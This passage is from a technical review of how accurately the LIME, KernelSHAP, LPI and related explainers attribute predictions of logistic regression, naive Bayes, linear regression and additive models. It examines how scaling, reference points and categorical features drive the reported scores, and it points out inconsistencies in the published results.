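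### Instances within a dataset

The correlations also vary widely between instances of the same dataset. In the earlier version of the paper, LIME's correlations on logistic regression are widely spread on Breast Cancer, Pima Indians, Banknote, Iris and Haberman, with medians close to zero or below. On Adult, Rahnama and colleagues report that LIME's explanations range from the lowest accuracy to the highest.

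Part of this spread arises because a ranking error changes Spearman's correlation more when a dataset has fewer features. Haberman has three features, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. On Breast Cancer, with thirty features, the same mistake lowers it to 0.9996. If an explainer ranked the features at random, its correlations would average zero on both datasets, but with a standard deviation of 0.71 for three features and 0.19 for thirty.

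Some instances are also harder to explain than others. A patient who is close to average on every measurement has standardised values near zero, so the raw contributions in a logistic regression are small. The order of those contributions then depends on small differences, which a slightly inaccurate explainer will get wrong. A patient with one or two extreme values is much easier to explain.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues also measured how stable the explanations are, using the *local Lipschitz value*. This is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the instance, among instances close to the one being explained. Lower values mean more stable explanations. On logistic regression, the averages are 2.17 for LIME, 0.17 for SHAP and 0.19 for LPI. On naive Bayes, they are 2.62, 0.44 and 0.90, respectively.

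Stability is a poor guide to accuracy. On Haberman with naive Bayes, LIME is extremely stable (0.014) and LPI extremely unstable (5.67), yet LPI's correlation with the ground truth is slightly higher. The raw contributions in Gaussian naive Bayes are parabolas, which can be steep, so an accurate explanation has to change as quickly as they do. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that researchers should study the two properties separately.

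### Changing the preprocessing

The most revealing experiment changes only the preparation of the numerical columns. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues repeated the whole test with robust scaling and with *min-max scaling*, which subtracts a column's minimum and divides by its range. They scaled the data before training, so each run has its own classifiers and its own ground truth. These are the average rank correlations:

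| Classifier and explainer | Standard | Min-max | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, LIME | 0.497 | 0.150 | 0.315 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.618 |
| Logistic regression, LPI | 0.550 | 0.165 | 0.303 |
| Naive Bayes, LIME | 0.552 | 0.641 | 0.596 |
| Naive Bayes, SHAP | 0.401 | 0.414 | 0.401 |
| Naive Bayes, LPI | 0.629 | 0.626 | 0.628 |

On logistic regression, switching from standardisation to min-max scaling cuts LIME's average from 0.497 to 0.15 and LPI's from 0.55 to 0.165, while SHAP's stays the same. Switching to robust scaling instead raises SHAP's average from 0.396 to 0.618. SHAP ranks last with standardised data but first with either alternative, where it also leads on cosine and Euclidean similarity.

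Scaling hardly changes the classifiers' accuracy. The accuracy of logistic regression differs by at most 3.5 percentage points between scalings (on Spambase, from 92.1% to 88.6%), and that of naive Bayes by at most half a point. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues therefore rule out predictive performance as the cause. They suggest that the explainers may rely on implicit assumptions about how features are distributed, but they do not explain why the effect appears with only one of the two classifiers.

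The algebra of the ground truth answers most of this. All three scalings replace x_j with (x_j − a_j) / b_j, where a_j is the column's mean, minimum or median. Without a penalty on the weights, a logistic regression compensates for the divisor by making the weight b_j times as large. The raw contribution is then

w_j (x_j − a_j)

where w_j is the weight in the original units. The divisor has dropped out, but a_j is still there, so the choice of scaling decides the point from which the ground truth measures each feature.

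Suppose a model of loan default adds 0.05 to the log-odds for each year of age and 0.3 for each credit card. The borrowers' minimum age is 18 and their average age is 40, and their minimum number of cards is 0 and the average is 2. For a borrower aged 41 with three cards, after min-max scaling, age contributes 0.05 × (41 − 18) = 1.15 and cards contribute 0.3 × (3 − 0) = 0.9, so age ranks first. After standardisation, age contributes 0.05 × (41 − 40) = 0.05 and cards contribute 0.3 × (3 − 2) = 0.3, so cards rank first. The intercept absorbs the difference, so her predicted probability of default is the same in both cases.

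LPI's scores for this borrower would not change, because LPI always compares her with the other rows. LPI measures from the mean, so for numerical columns it should agree best with the ground truth when that is also measured from the mean, as it is on standardised data. LPI does score highest there, as does LIME. SHAP scores highest with robust scaling, perhaps because its background data sat close to the medians, but without the settings this is only a guess.

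Scaling has no such effect in Gaussian naive Bayes. Subtracting a_j from x_j and dividing by b_j changes the class means in the same way and divides the standard deviations by b_j. x_j stays the same number of standard deviations from each class mean, and the ratio of the two standard deviations doesn't change, so every log likelihood ratio stays the same.

The naive Bayes averages for SHAP and LPI are therefore almost constant. LIME's average rises from 0.596 with robust scaling to 0.641 with min-max scaling, which is hard to explain. More than half of the rise comes from one dataset, Titanic, where the correlation jumps from 0.259 to 0.825. Sampling noise is unlikely to produce a jump that large.

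In logistic regression, the penalties apply to the scaled weights, so a different scaling can also produce a slightly different model. The small changes in accuracy suggest that this effect matters less than the change of zero point, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The numbers are also less reliable than their three decimal places imply. For logistic regression with min-max scaling, the earlier version of the paper ranked LIME first, with an average rank of 1.5, compared with 1.9 for SHAP and 2.6 for LPI, but SHAP is far ahead in the later averages. The journal version reports lower averages on the same twenty datasets, between 0.115 and 0.258 with standardised data. Anyone repeating the test will also have to work out which data to use, because the list of sources gives one link for both Churn and Thera and another for both Audit and HR.

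### Is there only one true decomposition?

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues argue that raw contributions are the true scores because the fitted parameters distinguish them from every other set of scores with the same total. The preprocessing results are relevant to this argument.

One objection is that even a purely additive model has no unique additive explanation when its components are correlated, as *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) points out. Suppose two columns always have the same value. A model with weights of 1 and 3 then makes the same prediction for every real row as a model with weights of 2 and 2, so those predictions don't determine how to split the credit between the columns.

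Appealing to the fitted parameters is a good reply here. The two models have different weights, so their predictions differ when one column changes without the other. LIME, LPI and the usual marginal version of SHAP all create such rows, so they have the information to tell the two models apart. An explainer that used only realistic rows would lack that information, and it would be unfair to score it against the weights of one model rather than the other.

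The reply doesn't work for the zero point. The borrower in the example gets the same prediction under either scaling, but her largest "true" contribution is her age under one and her credit cards under the other. The true explanation of her prediction therefore depends on a data preparation step that has no effect on the prediction and that she will probably never hear about. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues could correctly describe the scaled columns as the model's real inputs, which it multiplies by its weights, but the explanation would still depend on that step.

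The difference between two people, however, is the same under all of these scalings. The age term is 0.5 higher for the 41-year-old than for a 31-year-old borrower, wherever the zero point lies. The fitted parameters determine such differences uniquely, but a score for one person also depends on the reference point she is compared with. In this test, the scaler determined the reference point for the ground truth, and each explainer's settings determined it for the explanations.

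## The extended test on forty datasets, with linear regression as a comparison

The journal version of the log-odds test adds linear regression, which doesn't need log-odds. It predicts a number, such as a price, with the sum w_0 + w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d, so each raw contribution w_j x_j is already part of the prediction. Rahnama and colleagues fitted linear regressions to twenty new datasets and reran the logistic regression and naive Bayes tests on the original twenty. They again evaluated LIME, KernelSHAP and LPI by the rank correlation between the absolute values of their scores and those of the raw contributions. They reasoned that an accurate explainer should average above 0.7 and never below 0.5.

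### Results on linear regression

LIME averages 0.885 and SHAP 0.920. Their lowest scores on any dataset are 0.747 and 0.845, so both pass on every dataset. LPI averages only 0.677. It has the best score on six datasets, reaching 0.997 on simulated data, but falls to 0.143 on a red wine dataset and −0.105 on Quakes, which has three features.

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that additive explainers have an advantage when the model is a linear regression, but LPI's formula gives reason to doubt this. On an additive function, LPI gives the centred contributions with their signs reversed, and on standardised columns these are the same size as the raw contributions. Since the test ignores signs, LPI should score almost exactly 1 on every dataset. Its low scores suggest that some part of the experiment, such as the scaling or the rows LPI drew from, differed from the published description.

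The pass also depends on ignoring signs. On linear regression, the average cosine similarity is 0.05 for LIME, 0.075 for SHAP and −0.342 for LPI. A cosine between two lists of absolute values can't be negative, so this measure must have used signed scores. An explainer with the right order and the right signs would have a cosine close to 1 (or −1 for LPI, whose sign is reversed). Either many of the signs are wrong or the calculation is. The same comparison of measures gives average rank correlations of 0.904 for LIME and 0.507 for LPI, which don't match the 0.885 and 0.677 reported elsewhere in the article.

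The twenty datasets are also limited in variety. Ten of them belong to three families of related tables with eight features each, and only two of the twenty have more than eleven features.

### Results on the classifiers

All three explainers fail on classification. On logistic regression, LIME has the highest average at 0.258, followed by LPI at 0.237 and SHAP at 0.212. On naive Bayes, SHAP has the highest average at 0.228, followed by LIME at 0.137 and LPI at 0.115.

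On Audit, the best average correlations are 0.075 for logistic regression (LIME) and 0.061 for naive Bayes (SHAP), which are close enough to zero that the rankings were about as good as random ones. Rahnama and colleagues take these averages to mean that even the best explainer failed to rank the top features correctly for 10% of the instances, but an average correlation doesn't measure the share of instances ranked correctly. A few averages are much worse than random, such as −0.548 for LPI on Adult and −0.525 for LIME on Insurance, both with naive Bayes.

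Good and bad results divide almost perfectly by whether the dataset has categorical features. Every average above 0.5 comes from the six datasets without them: Banknote, Breast Cancer, Haberman, Iris, Pima Indians and Spambase. The highest average on the other fourteen is 0.487, for LIME on Loan with logistic regression.

The overall averages are too close together to show which explainer is best. Rahnama and colleagues checked this with a Friedman test, which ranks the explainers from first to third on each dataset and adds up the ranks. The test then calculates the probability of totals at least this uneven if the explainers were equally good. For linear regression, this probability is 0.032, and a follow-up test found a significant difference between SHAP and LPI. For the classifiers, it is about 0.83, so there is no evidence of a difference.

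The article gives the same test statistic, 0.363, for both classifiers, which is probably a copying error. Repeating the test on the published averages gives about 0.1 for logistic regression (p = 0.95) and 4.0 for naive Bayes (p = 0.14). Neither result is significant, though SHAP's lead on naive Bayes looks less like chance than it would with a statistic of 0.363. The three methods nearly tie on logistic regression, with rank totals of 39 for LIME, 40 for SHAP and 41 for LPI.

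The top-ranked method also depends on the measure of agreement. On logistic regression, LPI has the highest cosine similarity (0.253, against 0.036 for SHAP and 0.008 for LIME), but SHAP leads narrowly on Euclidean similarity.

### Why the scores moved between the two versions

All six averages are far below those of the first test, which LPI won on both classifiers, although the datasets, explainers and ground truth are the same. Separating the datasets by column type shows where the scores fell:

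| Classifier and explainer | Six datasets without categorical features: first test | Six datasets without categorical features: journal version | Fourteen datasets with categorical features: first test | Fourteen datasets with categorical features: journal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, LIME | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
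| Logistic regression, LPI | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Naive Bayes, LIME | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Naive Bayes, SHAP | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Naive Bayes, LPI | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | −0.13 |

The scores hardly changed on the six datasets with only numerical columns. LPI's twelve scores on them, six for each classifier, are identical to three decimals in the two versions. The averages fell sharply on datasets with some categorical columns. The largest change was on Adult with naive Bayes, where LPI's score fell from 0.752 to −0.548.

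The two versions describe protocols that differ in two ways. In the first test, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues explained class 1 in every two-class problem, but in the journal version they explained whichever class the model predicted. This should not affect the rank correlations. Switching from class 1 to class 0 reverses the sign of the log-odds, and therefore of every contribution and score, but the comparison uses absolute values.

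They also tuned each logistic regression over 100 trials instead of 10. Different penalties could change the weights, but LPI's identical scores suggest that the models stayed the same on the six numerical datasets. Tuning can't explain the fall on naive Bayes either, because they tuned only the logistic regressions.

A change in how categorical columns were treated would fit the evidence better. Naive Bayes is as accurate on the six numerical datasets in the journal version as in the earlier one, but its accuracy dropped sharply on several of the others: from 95% to 7% on Insurance, from 75% to 38% on HR, from 84% to 42% on Seismic and from 81% to 56% on Adult. Gaussian naive Bayes fits a bell curve to each 0/1 column, and that curve can be extremely narrow if a category is rare. A small change in how the code prepares these columns could therefore change the model substantially. Both versions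 say only that the categorical features are one-hot encoded, so this explanation remains an inference.

### Which properties of the data matter

Rahnama and colleagues looked for properties of the data or the model that are associated with high or low scores. On synthetic data, they varied one property at a time. On the real data, they plotted each dataset's average score against each property and fitted a straight line.

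For numerical features, the researchers generated datasets with 1 to 45 columns, making a fifth of the columns uninformative. For categorical features, they started with 40 numerical columns and made more and more of them categorical. To vary model accuracy, they fitted twenty versions of each model with different settings. They examined correlation only on the real data, counting a pair of features as correlated if its Pearson correlation was above 0.75.

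| As this increases | Data | Linear regression | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features | Synthetic | LPI falls, others steady | SHAP rises, LIME falls | All fall |
| Numerical features | Real | Little change | LIME rises | LIME and SHAP fall |
| Categorical features | Synthetic | All fall | LIME and SHAP fall slightly | SHAP falls |
| Categorical features | Real | Not reported | All fall | All fall |
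| Correlated pairs | Real | Not reported | LIME and SHAP rise | LIME and SHAP rise |
| Model accuracy | Synthetic | All fall | All rise | All rise |
| Model accuracy | Real | LPI falls | All fall | All rise |

Categorical features have the most consistent effect, and they probably account for some of the other trends on the real data, such as the one with model accuracy. Eight of the logistic regressions classify at least 99% of the test rows correctly, and seven of those eight datasets have categorical features. LIME averages 0.03 on those seven. The least accurate logistic regression, at 66%, is on Haberman, which has no categorical features, and LIME scores 0.695 there. Across these datasets, LIME's score falls as accuracy rises, even if accuracy itself has no influence on the explanations. For naive Bayes, the score rises with accuracy, perhaps because the least accurate models are on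 datasets with categorical features.

The same problem affects the count of numerical features. LIME's score on logistic regression fell with more numerical features on the synthetic data but rose on the real data. Two of the real datasets with the most numerical columns, Spambase and Breast Cancer, are also among the six with no categorical columns, and LIME did well on both.

The result for correlated features contradicts earlier work by Gosiewska and Biecek (*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, 2019) and others, who used synthetic examples to argue that correlation makes local explanations less accurate. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that correlation hardly matters here because their models have no interaction terms. That would be a good reason to expect no effect. LIME and KernelSHAP also fill in each column independently, so correlated columns needn't distort their estimates for an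 additive function.

The extended test doesn't show why scores were higher on datasets with more correlated pairs of features. Those datasets may simply have more numerical measurements. Breast Cancer, for instance, records the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei. The finding is good evidence that correlation need not harm explanations of additive models, but weak evidence that it helps them. It also doesn't show what happens in models with interactions.

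### More samples, lower scores

Rahnama and colleagues also tested whether LIME and KernelSHAP produce better explanations with more samples, using a selection of datasets. On linear regression, LIME improved with sample size on Delta A, Treasury and Kin8Nm, while SHAP's scores stayed constant on every dataset tried. On the classifiers, both explainers improved up to 5,000 samples. Their scores then dropped sharply between 5,000 and 7,000 samples on Donors and Loan, but not on Breast Cancer.

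The SHAP scores are constant, as expected when a function is a sum of one term per feature. Adding feature j to a subset then always changes v(S) by the same amount, so the values v(S) lie exactly on the linear model that KernelSHAP fits. Once there are enough subsets to determine the coefficients, adding more does not change them.

The log-odds of both classifiers are also sums of one term per feature, so SHAP's scores should have been just as steady for these classifiers. KernelSHAP's automatic feature selection could make its scores less steady, since it can drop different columns at different sample sizes, but it wouldn't explain why LIME's scores dropped too.

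Another explanation, which Rahnama and colleagues base on earlier research, is that a larger sample may widen the neighbourhood around the instance, so that the local explanation becomes more like a global one. But in tabular LIME, the number of rows doesn't affect where the rows fall or how much weight each one gets. More rows only reduce the random error. Rahnama and colleagues also suggest that Breast Cancer escaped the drop because it has few numerical features, but it has thirty, more than Loan's five.

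They used 5,000 samples in the main test because that number gave the highest average scores. This slightly favours LIME and SHAP, which makes their failure on the classifiers more striking.

### Deletion and preservation

Most researchers have no ground truth and test explanations indirectly. In a *deletion* test, they replace the features that an explanation ranks highest with neutral values, and a large change in the prediction counts in the explanation's favour. In a *preservation* test, they replace the lowest-ranked features instead, and the change should be small. Rahnama and colleagues ran both tests while replacing a growing share of the features, and summarised each result by the area under the curve:

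| Model | Test | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Deletion (higher is better) | 244.4 | 249.0 | 243.4 |
| Linear regression | Preservation (lower is better) | 75.4 | 67.3 | 70.4 |
| Logistic regression | Deletion | 36.5 | 35.8 | 40.7 |
| Logistic regression | Preservation | 12.2 | 15.4 | 12.0 |
| Naive Bayes | Deletion | 44.9 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Naive Bayes | Preservation | 23.1 | 21.4 | 19.0 |

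On logistic regression, LPI comes first on both tests, although LIME has the highest rank correlation with the ground truth. LPI may do well because it measures nearly the same thing as the deletion test. If the neutral value is the column's average, replacing one feature changes the log-odds by that feature's centred contribution, and LPI ranks features by the size of this contribution.

Several of these averages are fragile. The linear regression scores are in the units of each dataset's output, so Wizmir, with a deletion score of about 2,200, affects the average far more than Delta A, with 0.02. On naive Bayes, the three explainers have identical deletion scores on seven of the twenty datasets, even where their rank correlations differ. LPI ranks first on preservation for naive Bayes only because of Spambase, where it scores 14.63 and the other two score 146.25. Without that dataset, LPI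 would have the worst average of the three. The 14.63 may have a misplaced decimal point, since it is a tenth of the other two scores.

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that doing well on these tests doesn't guarantee accuracy. They also object to the tests in principle, using a logistic regression trained on 1,000 synthetic rows. When an instance's value for a feature is close to the average, that feature gets almost no importance, even though it matters to the model. But their own ground truth has the same property on standardised data, where a feature at its average has a raw contribution of 0.

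### A linear function that passes and a linear function that fails

In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Local Feature Attribution Explanations*, Rahnama (2025) repeats the study's main conclusion that local explanations are faithful for linear regression but not for logistic regression or naive Bayes. In an online summary of the journal article, he calls the failure on the classifiers surprising. The failure on logistic regression is especially surprising because the explainers were working on the same kind of function as for linear regression.

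The log-odds of a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features, just like the prediction of a linear regression. If the two models had the same weights and feature columns, LIME, SHAP and LPI would receive the same numbers from both and produce the same scores, apart from sampling noise. The form of the function therefore can't explain why a method passes on one and fails on the other.

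In this experiment, LIME and SHAP explained the log-odds, which a linear model can reproduce perfectly for a logistic regression. This conflicts with the suggestion in Rahnama and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods fail because they explain probabilities with a linear model.

They also suggest that logistic regression and naive Bayes have more complex decision boundaries than linear regression. A logistic regression's boundary is where the log-odds are zero, which is a straight line with two features and a flat plane with three. Linear regression doesn't separate classes, so it has no decision boundary. The suggestion makes more sense for Gaussian naive Bayes, whose boundary is generally curved, but LPI scores about as well on the six numerical datasets with naive Bayes (0.68) as with logistic regression (0.71).

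They attribute the low scores for logistic regression on HR and Titanic to the models' poor predictive accuracy, which is 78% and 79% on the test rows. But LIME scores 0.841 on Pima Indians, where the model's accuracy is 80%, and −0.163 on Thera, where it is 100%. As in OpenXAI, low accuracy doesn't invalidate the ground truth.

They also attribute some low averages to a wide spread of scores within a dataset. A wide spread means that an explainer did well on some instances and badly on others, but it doesn't lower the average by itself. Chance errors alone would tend to produce averages near zero, but on Insurance with logistic regression, LIME, SHAP and LPI average −0.257, −0.172 and −0.201. That all three are negative suggests a systematic disagreement with the ground truth.

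Much of the contrast between logistic and linear regression disappears when the datasets have comparable columns. The regression datasets appear to have no categorical features, since Rahnama and colleagues list none and restrict their real-data analysis of such features to classification. The fair comparison is therefore with the six classification datasets that also have none. On those six, LIME averages 0.84 for logistic regression, against 0.885 for linear regression. LPI averages 0.71, slightly above its 0.677 for linear regression. SHAP averages 0.68, against 0.92 for linear regression, mainly because of low scores on Haberman (0.461) and Spambase (0.223). It averages 0.85 on the other four.

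The synthetic experiment supports this reading, because all three explainers also became less accurate on linear regression as the number of categorical features grew. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the prediction problem changed a great deal along with the columns. The linear regression's mean squared error was 0.03 in the first trial and between 6,200 and 160,000 in the rest.

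The type of column therefore explains the results better than the type of regression does, but it is still unclear why column type matters, because the function is linear with one-hot columns too. The cause may be a mismatch of reference points, as in the preprocessing runs. Standardising centres the numerical columns on zero, while the average of a 0/1 column is still the share of rows in that category.

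## Correcting for the reference point: SHAP and LIME on additive models

Raw contributions and SHAP values measure a feature's effect from different reference points. In a logistic regression, the raw contribution w_j x_j is relative to a feature value of zero, while the SHAP value is relative to the background data. Because of this difference, even a perfectly accurate SHAP explanation can get a very low score in the log-odds tests.

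### SHAP values for a weighted sum

Take the log-odds w_0 + Σ_j w_j x_j and the marginal value function, which fills in the unknown features from background rows. The terms for the known features are the same in every row. Each unknown term averages out to w_k m_k, where m_k is the mean of feature k in the background data. The value of a subset S is therefore

v(S) = w_0 + Σ_{j in S} w_j x_j + Σ_{k not in S} w_k m_k

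When feature j joins the subset, w_j x_j replaces w_j m_j and nothing else changes:

v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) = w_j (x_j − m_j)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on S, so the change is the same whatever order the features are added in. Shapley's formula averages this change over all orders. The SHAP value of feature j is therefore w_j (x_j − m_j), its centred contribution.

The same steps work for any function that is a sum of one term per feature, g_1(x_1) + … + g_d(x_d). The SHAP value of feature j is g_j(x_j) minus the average of g_j over the background rows. Correlations between features don't affect this value because each average involves only one column. They can affect it under a conditional value function, where knowing one feature's value changes the expected values of the others.

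Suppose a logistic regression predicts heart disease from three features, and the patient is a 50-year-old non-smoker who exercises five hours a week:

| Feature | Weight | Value | Background mean | Raw contribution | Centred contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.04 | 50 | 48 | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Weekly hours of exercise | −0.2 | 5 | 4 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Smoker | 1.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

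Age makes the largest raw contribution and smoking the smallest, but the order is reversed for the centred contributions. The Spearman correlation between them is therefore −1, the lowest possible, and the cosine similarity is 0.44, even though the SHAP values contain no error. SHAP compares the patient with the average of the background data, where a fifth of people smoke, so not smoking contributes most. Age dominates the raw contributions because they are measured from a baseline of age zero, no smoking and no exercise.

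Adding each feature's average contribution, w_j m_j, to its SHAP value converts one list into the other. The average contributions here are 1.92, −0.8 and 0.3, and adding them to the SHAP values 0.08, −0.2 and −0.3 gives 2.0, −1.0 and 0.

### How few subsets KernelSHAP needs

For an additive function, the values v(S) already lie on the linear model that KernelSHAP fits:

v(S) = v(empty set) + Σ_{j in S} φ_j

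where φ_j is the centred contribution. The true scores fit every subset without error, so the weights from the Shapley kernel make no difference. They would only matter if the regression had to trade an error on one subset against an error on another.

The d unknown scores must add up to the model's output minus the average output. This gives one equation, so d − 1 suitably chosen subsets are enough to find all the scores. In the heart disease example, knowing only age raises v by 0.08, and knowing only exercise lowers it by 0.2. The patient's log-odds are 0.42 below the average, which leaves −0.3 for smoking. Spambase has 58 features, so it needs 57 subsets, and the log-odds tests used 5,000.

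According to the documentation of Alibi, an explanation library that includes KernelSHAP, KernelSHAP's estimates vary with the background data and the number of subsets sampled. For an additive function, only the background data should matter. R-bloggers' *SHAP Values of Additive Models* (2024) reports that different SHAP algorithms no longer agree exactly on such a function when the background data differ from the training data, or when there are more than about ten features, too many for an exact calculation. The effect of the background data follows from the formula, but the number of features shouldn't affect KernelSHAP as long as it keeps every feature in the regression.

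The R package kernelshap has a shortcut for additive models that takes the centred contributions directly from the fitted terms. According to its manual, the shortcut should match KernelSHAP when KernelSHAP uses the full training data as background, which is usually too slow in practice. For a linear function, a short summary of the data works as well if it keeps the column means. For a curved term, the summary must also keep the average of the curve.

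By default, however, the Python package may not keep every feature. It selects features with a debiased lasso. A lasso adds a penalty to the regression proportional to the absolute size of each coefficient, so a coefficient becomes exactly zero if it would improve the fit by less than it adds to the penalty. The package then refits the regression on the remaining features without the penalty. Older versions use AIC by default to choose how many features to keep, and newer versions keep at most ten.

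The remaining features also get slightly wrong scores, because the scores must still add up to the same total. If the software dropped age from the heart disease example, the scores for exercise and smoking would have to add up to −0.42 instead of −0.5. The regression would split the missing 0.08 equally between them and return −0.16 and −0.26. Neither default would drop anything with only three features, but on a table with many features, the software can drop many small effects.

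A rank correlation penalises the resulting ties. If an explainer puts the ten largest of 58 contributions in perfect order and scores the other 48 as zero, its Spearman correlation with the true ranking is 0.66. A user who looks only at the top ten features would see no mistake.

### A test that adds the averages back

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?*, corrected for these differences before comparing explanations with the true effects. Their models add up known *effects*, each depending on one feature or a small group. On tabular data they used generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and neural networks that add up the outputs of separate small networks. In a GAM for classification, the sum is the log-odds.

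The correction for SHAP adds each feature's average true contribution, calculated from the background data, to its SHAP value. The correction for LIME turns binning off, so each coefficient is a slope on a standardised column. Dividing the coefficient by the column's standard deviation gives the slope in the original units, and multiplying that slope by the feature's value gives a contribution. If the model is linear and LIME finds the correct slope, this contribution is w_j x_j.

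Effects that depend on several features need another step, because LIME and SHAP score features one at a time. The MatchEffects algorithm groups all features that share an effect, directly or through other features. It then compares the sum of the explainer's scores in each group with the sum of the group's true effects. For example, if a model has an effect that depends on both age and income, MatchEffects adds the scores for age and income before making the comparison.

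Carmichael and Scheirer also chose the software settings with accuracy in mind. LIME could use every feature and drew 5,000 rows. KernelSHAP used a background of 100 rows that summarised the data by k-means clustering. They turned off KernelSHAP's feature selection because, they explain, it would have filtered out far too many features.

They measured the error as the *cosine distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. As Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, point out, it runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions, and 1 means that the two lists are at right angles. These are the averages for the three tabular datasets:

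| Dataset | Model | SHAP | LIME | MAPLE | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| FICO (HELOC) | GAM | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| FICO (HELOC) | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| Boston housing | GAM | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston housing | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |

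MAPLE fits a local linear model, using a random forest to weight the rows. PDP (partial dependence plot) scores a feature by the model's average output when every row has the instance's value for that feature.

SHAP is almost perfect on all six models. In OpenXAI, which also used COMPAS and HELOC, KernelSHAP agreed poorly with the weights of a logistic regression. The models and measures differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a near-perfect result for the same method on the same data makes it unlikely that the data are too hard for KernelSHAP.

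Carmichael and Scheirer also ran the conditional version of SHAP on the Boston data. Its distances were 0.111 for the GAM and 0.209 for the neural network, far worse than those of the marginal version. This result follows from the derivation, although it surprised them. Conditional values split credit among correlated features, so they don't equal the centred contributions, and adding the averages back doesn't remove the difference.

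### How fair the corrections are

SHAP benefits more from its correction than the other explainers do from theirs. Even a useless explainer that gives every feature a score of zero would return the average contributions if it received SHAP's correction. In the heart disease example, these are (1.92, −0.8, 0.3), against true values of (2.0, −1.0, 0). The cosine distance between them is only 0.013, which is lower than for any LIME result in the table.

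Carmichael and Scheirer's other results suggest that SHAP's success isn't only due to this help. For one feature of the Boston neural network, based on the proportion of Black residents in a town, they report the root-mean-square error divided by the interquartile range of the contributions. This error is 0.129 for SHAP, 3.04 for LIME and 3.59 for MAPLE. If the true contributions were normally distributed, an explainer that always returned their average would have an error of 0.74. SHAP therefore probably captured how the effect varied, not just its average.

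A fairer comparison would subtract the averages from the ground truth and leave the SHAP values unchanged. The Euclidean distance would stay the same, because the differences between the two lists would not change. The cosine and the rank correlation would change, and the explainer that always returns zero would no longer get credit.

LIME's correction multiplies a slope by the feature's value, which equals the contribution only if the effect is a straight line through zero. Suppose the effect of a standardised feature is x². A straight line fitted to a symmetric sample is flat, so LIME's corrected contribution is 0 everywhere, although the true contribution at x = 2 is 4. LIME's correction also leaves out any constant in the effect, which SHAP's correction includes. Both problems may help explain why LIME does so badly on the GAMs, whose curves can bend a lot. LIME's much lower distances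 on the neural networks would make sense if the effects there are closer to straight lines, but this is a guess.

The PDP results are probably the clearest case of a missing correction. For an additive function, the partial dependence of a feature is its centred contribution plus the model's average output. The curve therefore has the right shape but the wrong height, and Carmichael and Scheirer describe no adjustment for this. If the intercept in the heart disease example is −2, the average log-odds are −0.58 and the PDP scores are −0.50, −0.78 and −0.88. Their cosine distance from the raw contributions is 1.08, even though subtracting the average log-odds from each score would give the exact SHAP values. Carmichael and Scheirer note that some of the explained curves match the true ones apart from an offset, and that this changes the ranking of features.

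They also asked whether explainers that reproduce the model's output more closely give better explanations. The rank correlation between closeness to the model's output and explanation quality was 1.0 for the COMPAS neural network but 0.2 for the FICO GAM. With four or five explainers per model, these correlations are too imprecise to answer the question.

### Two thousand synthetic models

Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 random formulas with 2 to 1,024 features. The formulas combine operations such as products, ratios, logarithms and powers, and some effects depend on two or three features at once. They drew all feature values from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. SHAP was the most accurate explainer overall, but every explainer got worse as the number of features, interactions or features per interaction increased.

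SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas, PDP for 82%, MAPLE for 80%, conditional SHAP for 40% and LIME for 39%. MAPLE and conditional SHAP often ran out of time or memory. LIME usually failed because it generated rows for which the formula had no valid output. With binning off, LIME draws values from a normal distribution, and these values can fall outside the range from −1 to 1. Marginal SHAP takes each value from the background data, so each individual feature stays within its range.

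The failures distort the averages. Carmichael and Scheirer explain that LIME seems to improve as the number of features rises because, among the larger formulas, it succeeded only on the simpler ones. The average errors for LIME and SHAP therefore come from different sets of formulas.

SHAP's decline with interactions is harder to explain than it looks, because exact SHAP values would have zero error once the averages are added back, however complicated the interactions. MatchEffects adds up the scores within each group, so it doesn't test how SHAP divides an interaction among the features involved. The groups don't interact with one another, so v(S) is a sum of one part per group, and the exact Shapley values in each group add up to the group's true effect minus its average.

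The errors must therefore come from estimation or from the software. Inside a group with interactions, v(S) is not linear in the features, so KernelSHAP needs a good sample of subsets. By default, it samples only 4,096 of the 2^1,024 possible subsets for a formula with 1,024 features. The averages can also be slightly off if they are computed from different rows than SHAP's background data.

One of the paper's examples fits neither cause. For the formula x_1 + e^(x_4) + log(x_1 x_4) + x_4/x_1, Carmichael and Scheirer report an average cosine distance of 0.492 and a gap between SHAP and the truth that grows rapidly as one of the variables approaches zero. Only two features affect the output, and they form a single group. KernelSHAP always makes the scores add up to the output minus the average output, so their sum could be wrong by a constant but not by a growing amount. Numerical problems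 are a more likely cause, since the logarithm and the ratio can become extremely large near zero.

### What a user can do without the ground truth

Carmichael and Scheirer could add the average contributions because they knew the effects. A user of a black-box model generally can't determine the effects. Adding 5 to one effect and subtracting 5 from another changes both average contributions but leaves every prediction the same, so no explainer that works only from the model's outputs can detect the change.

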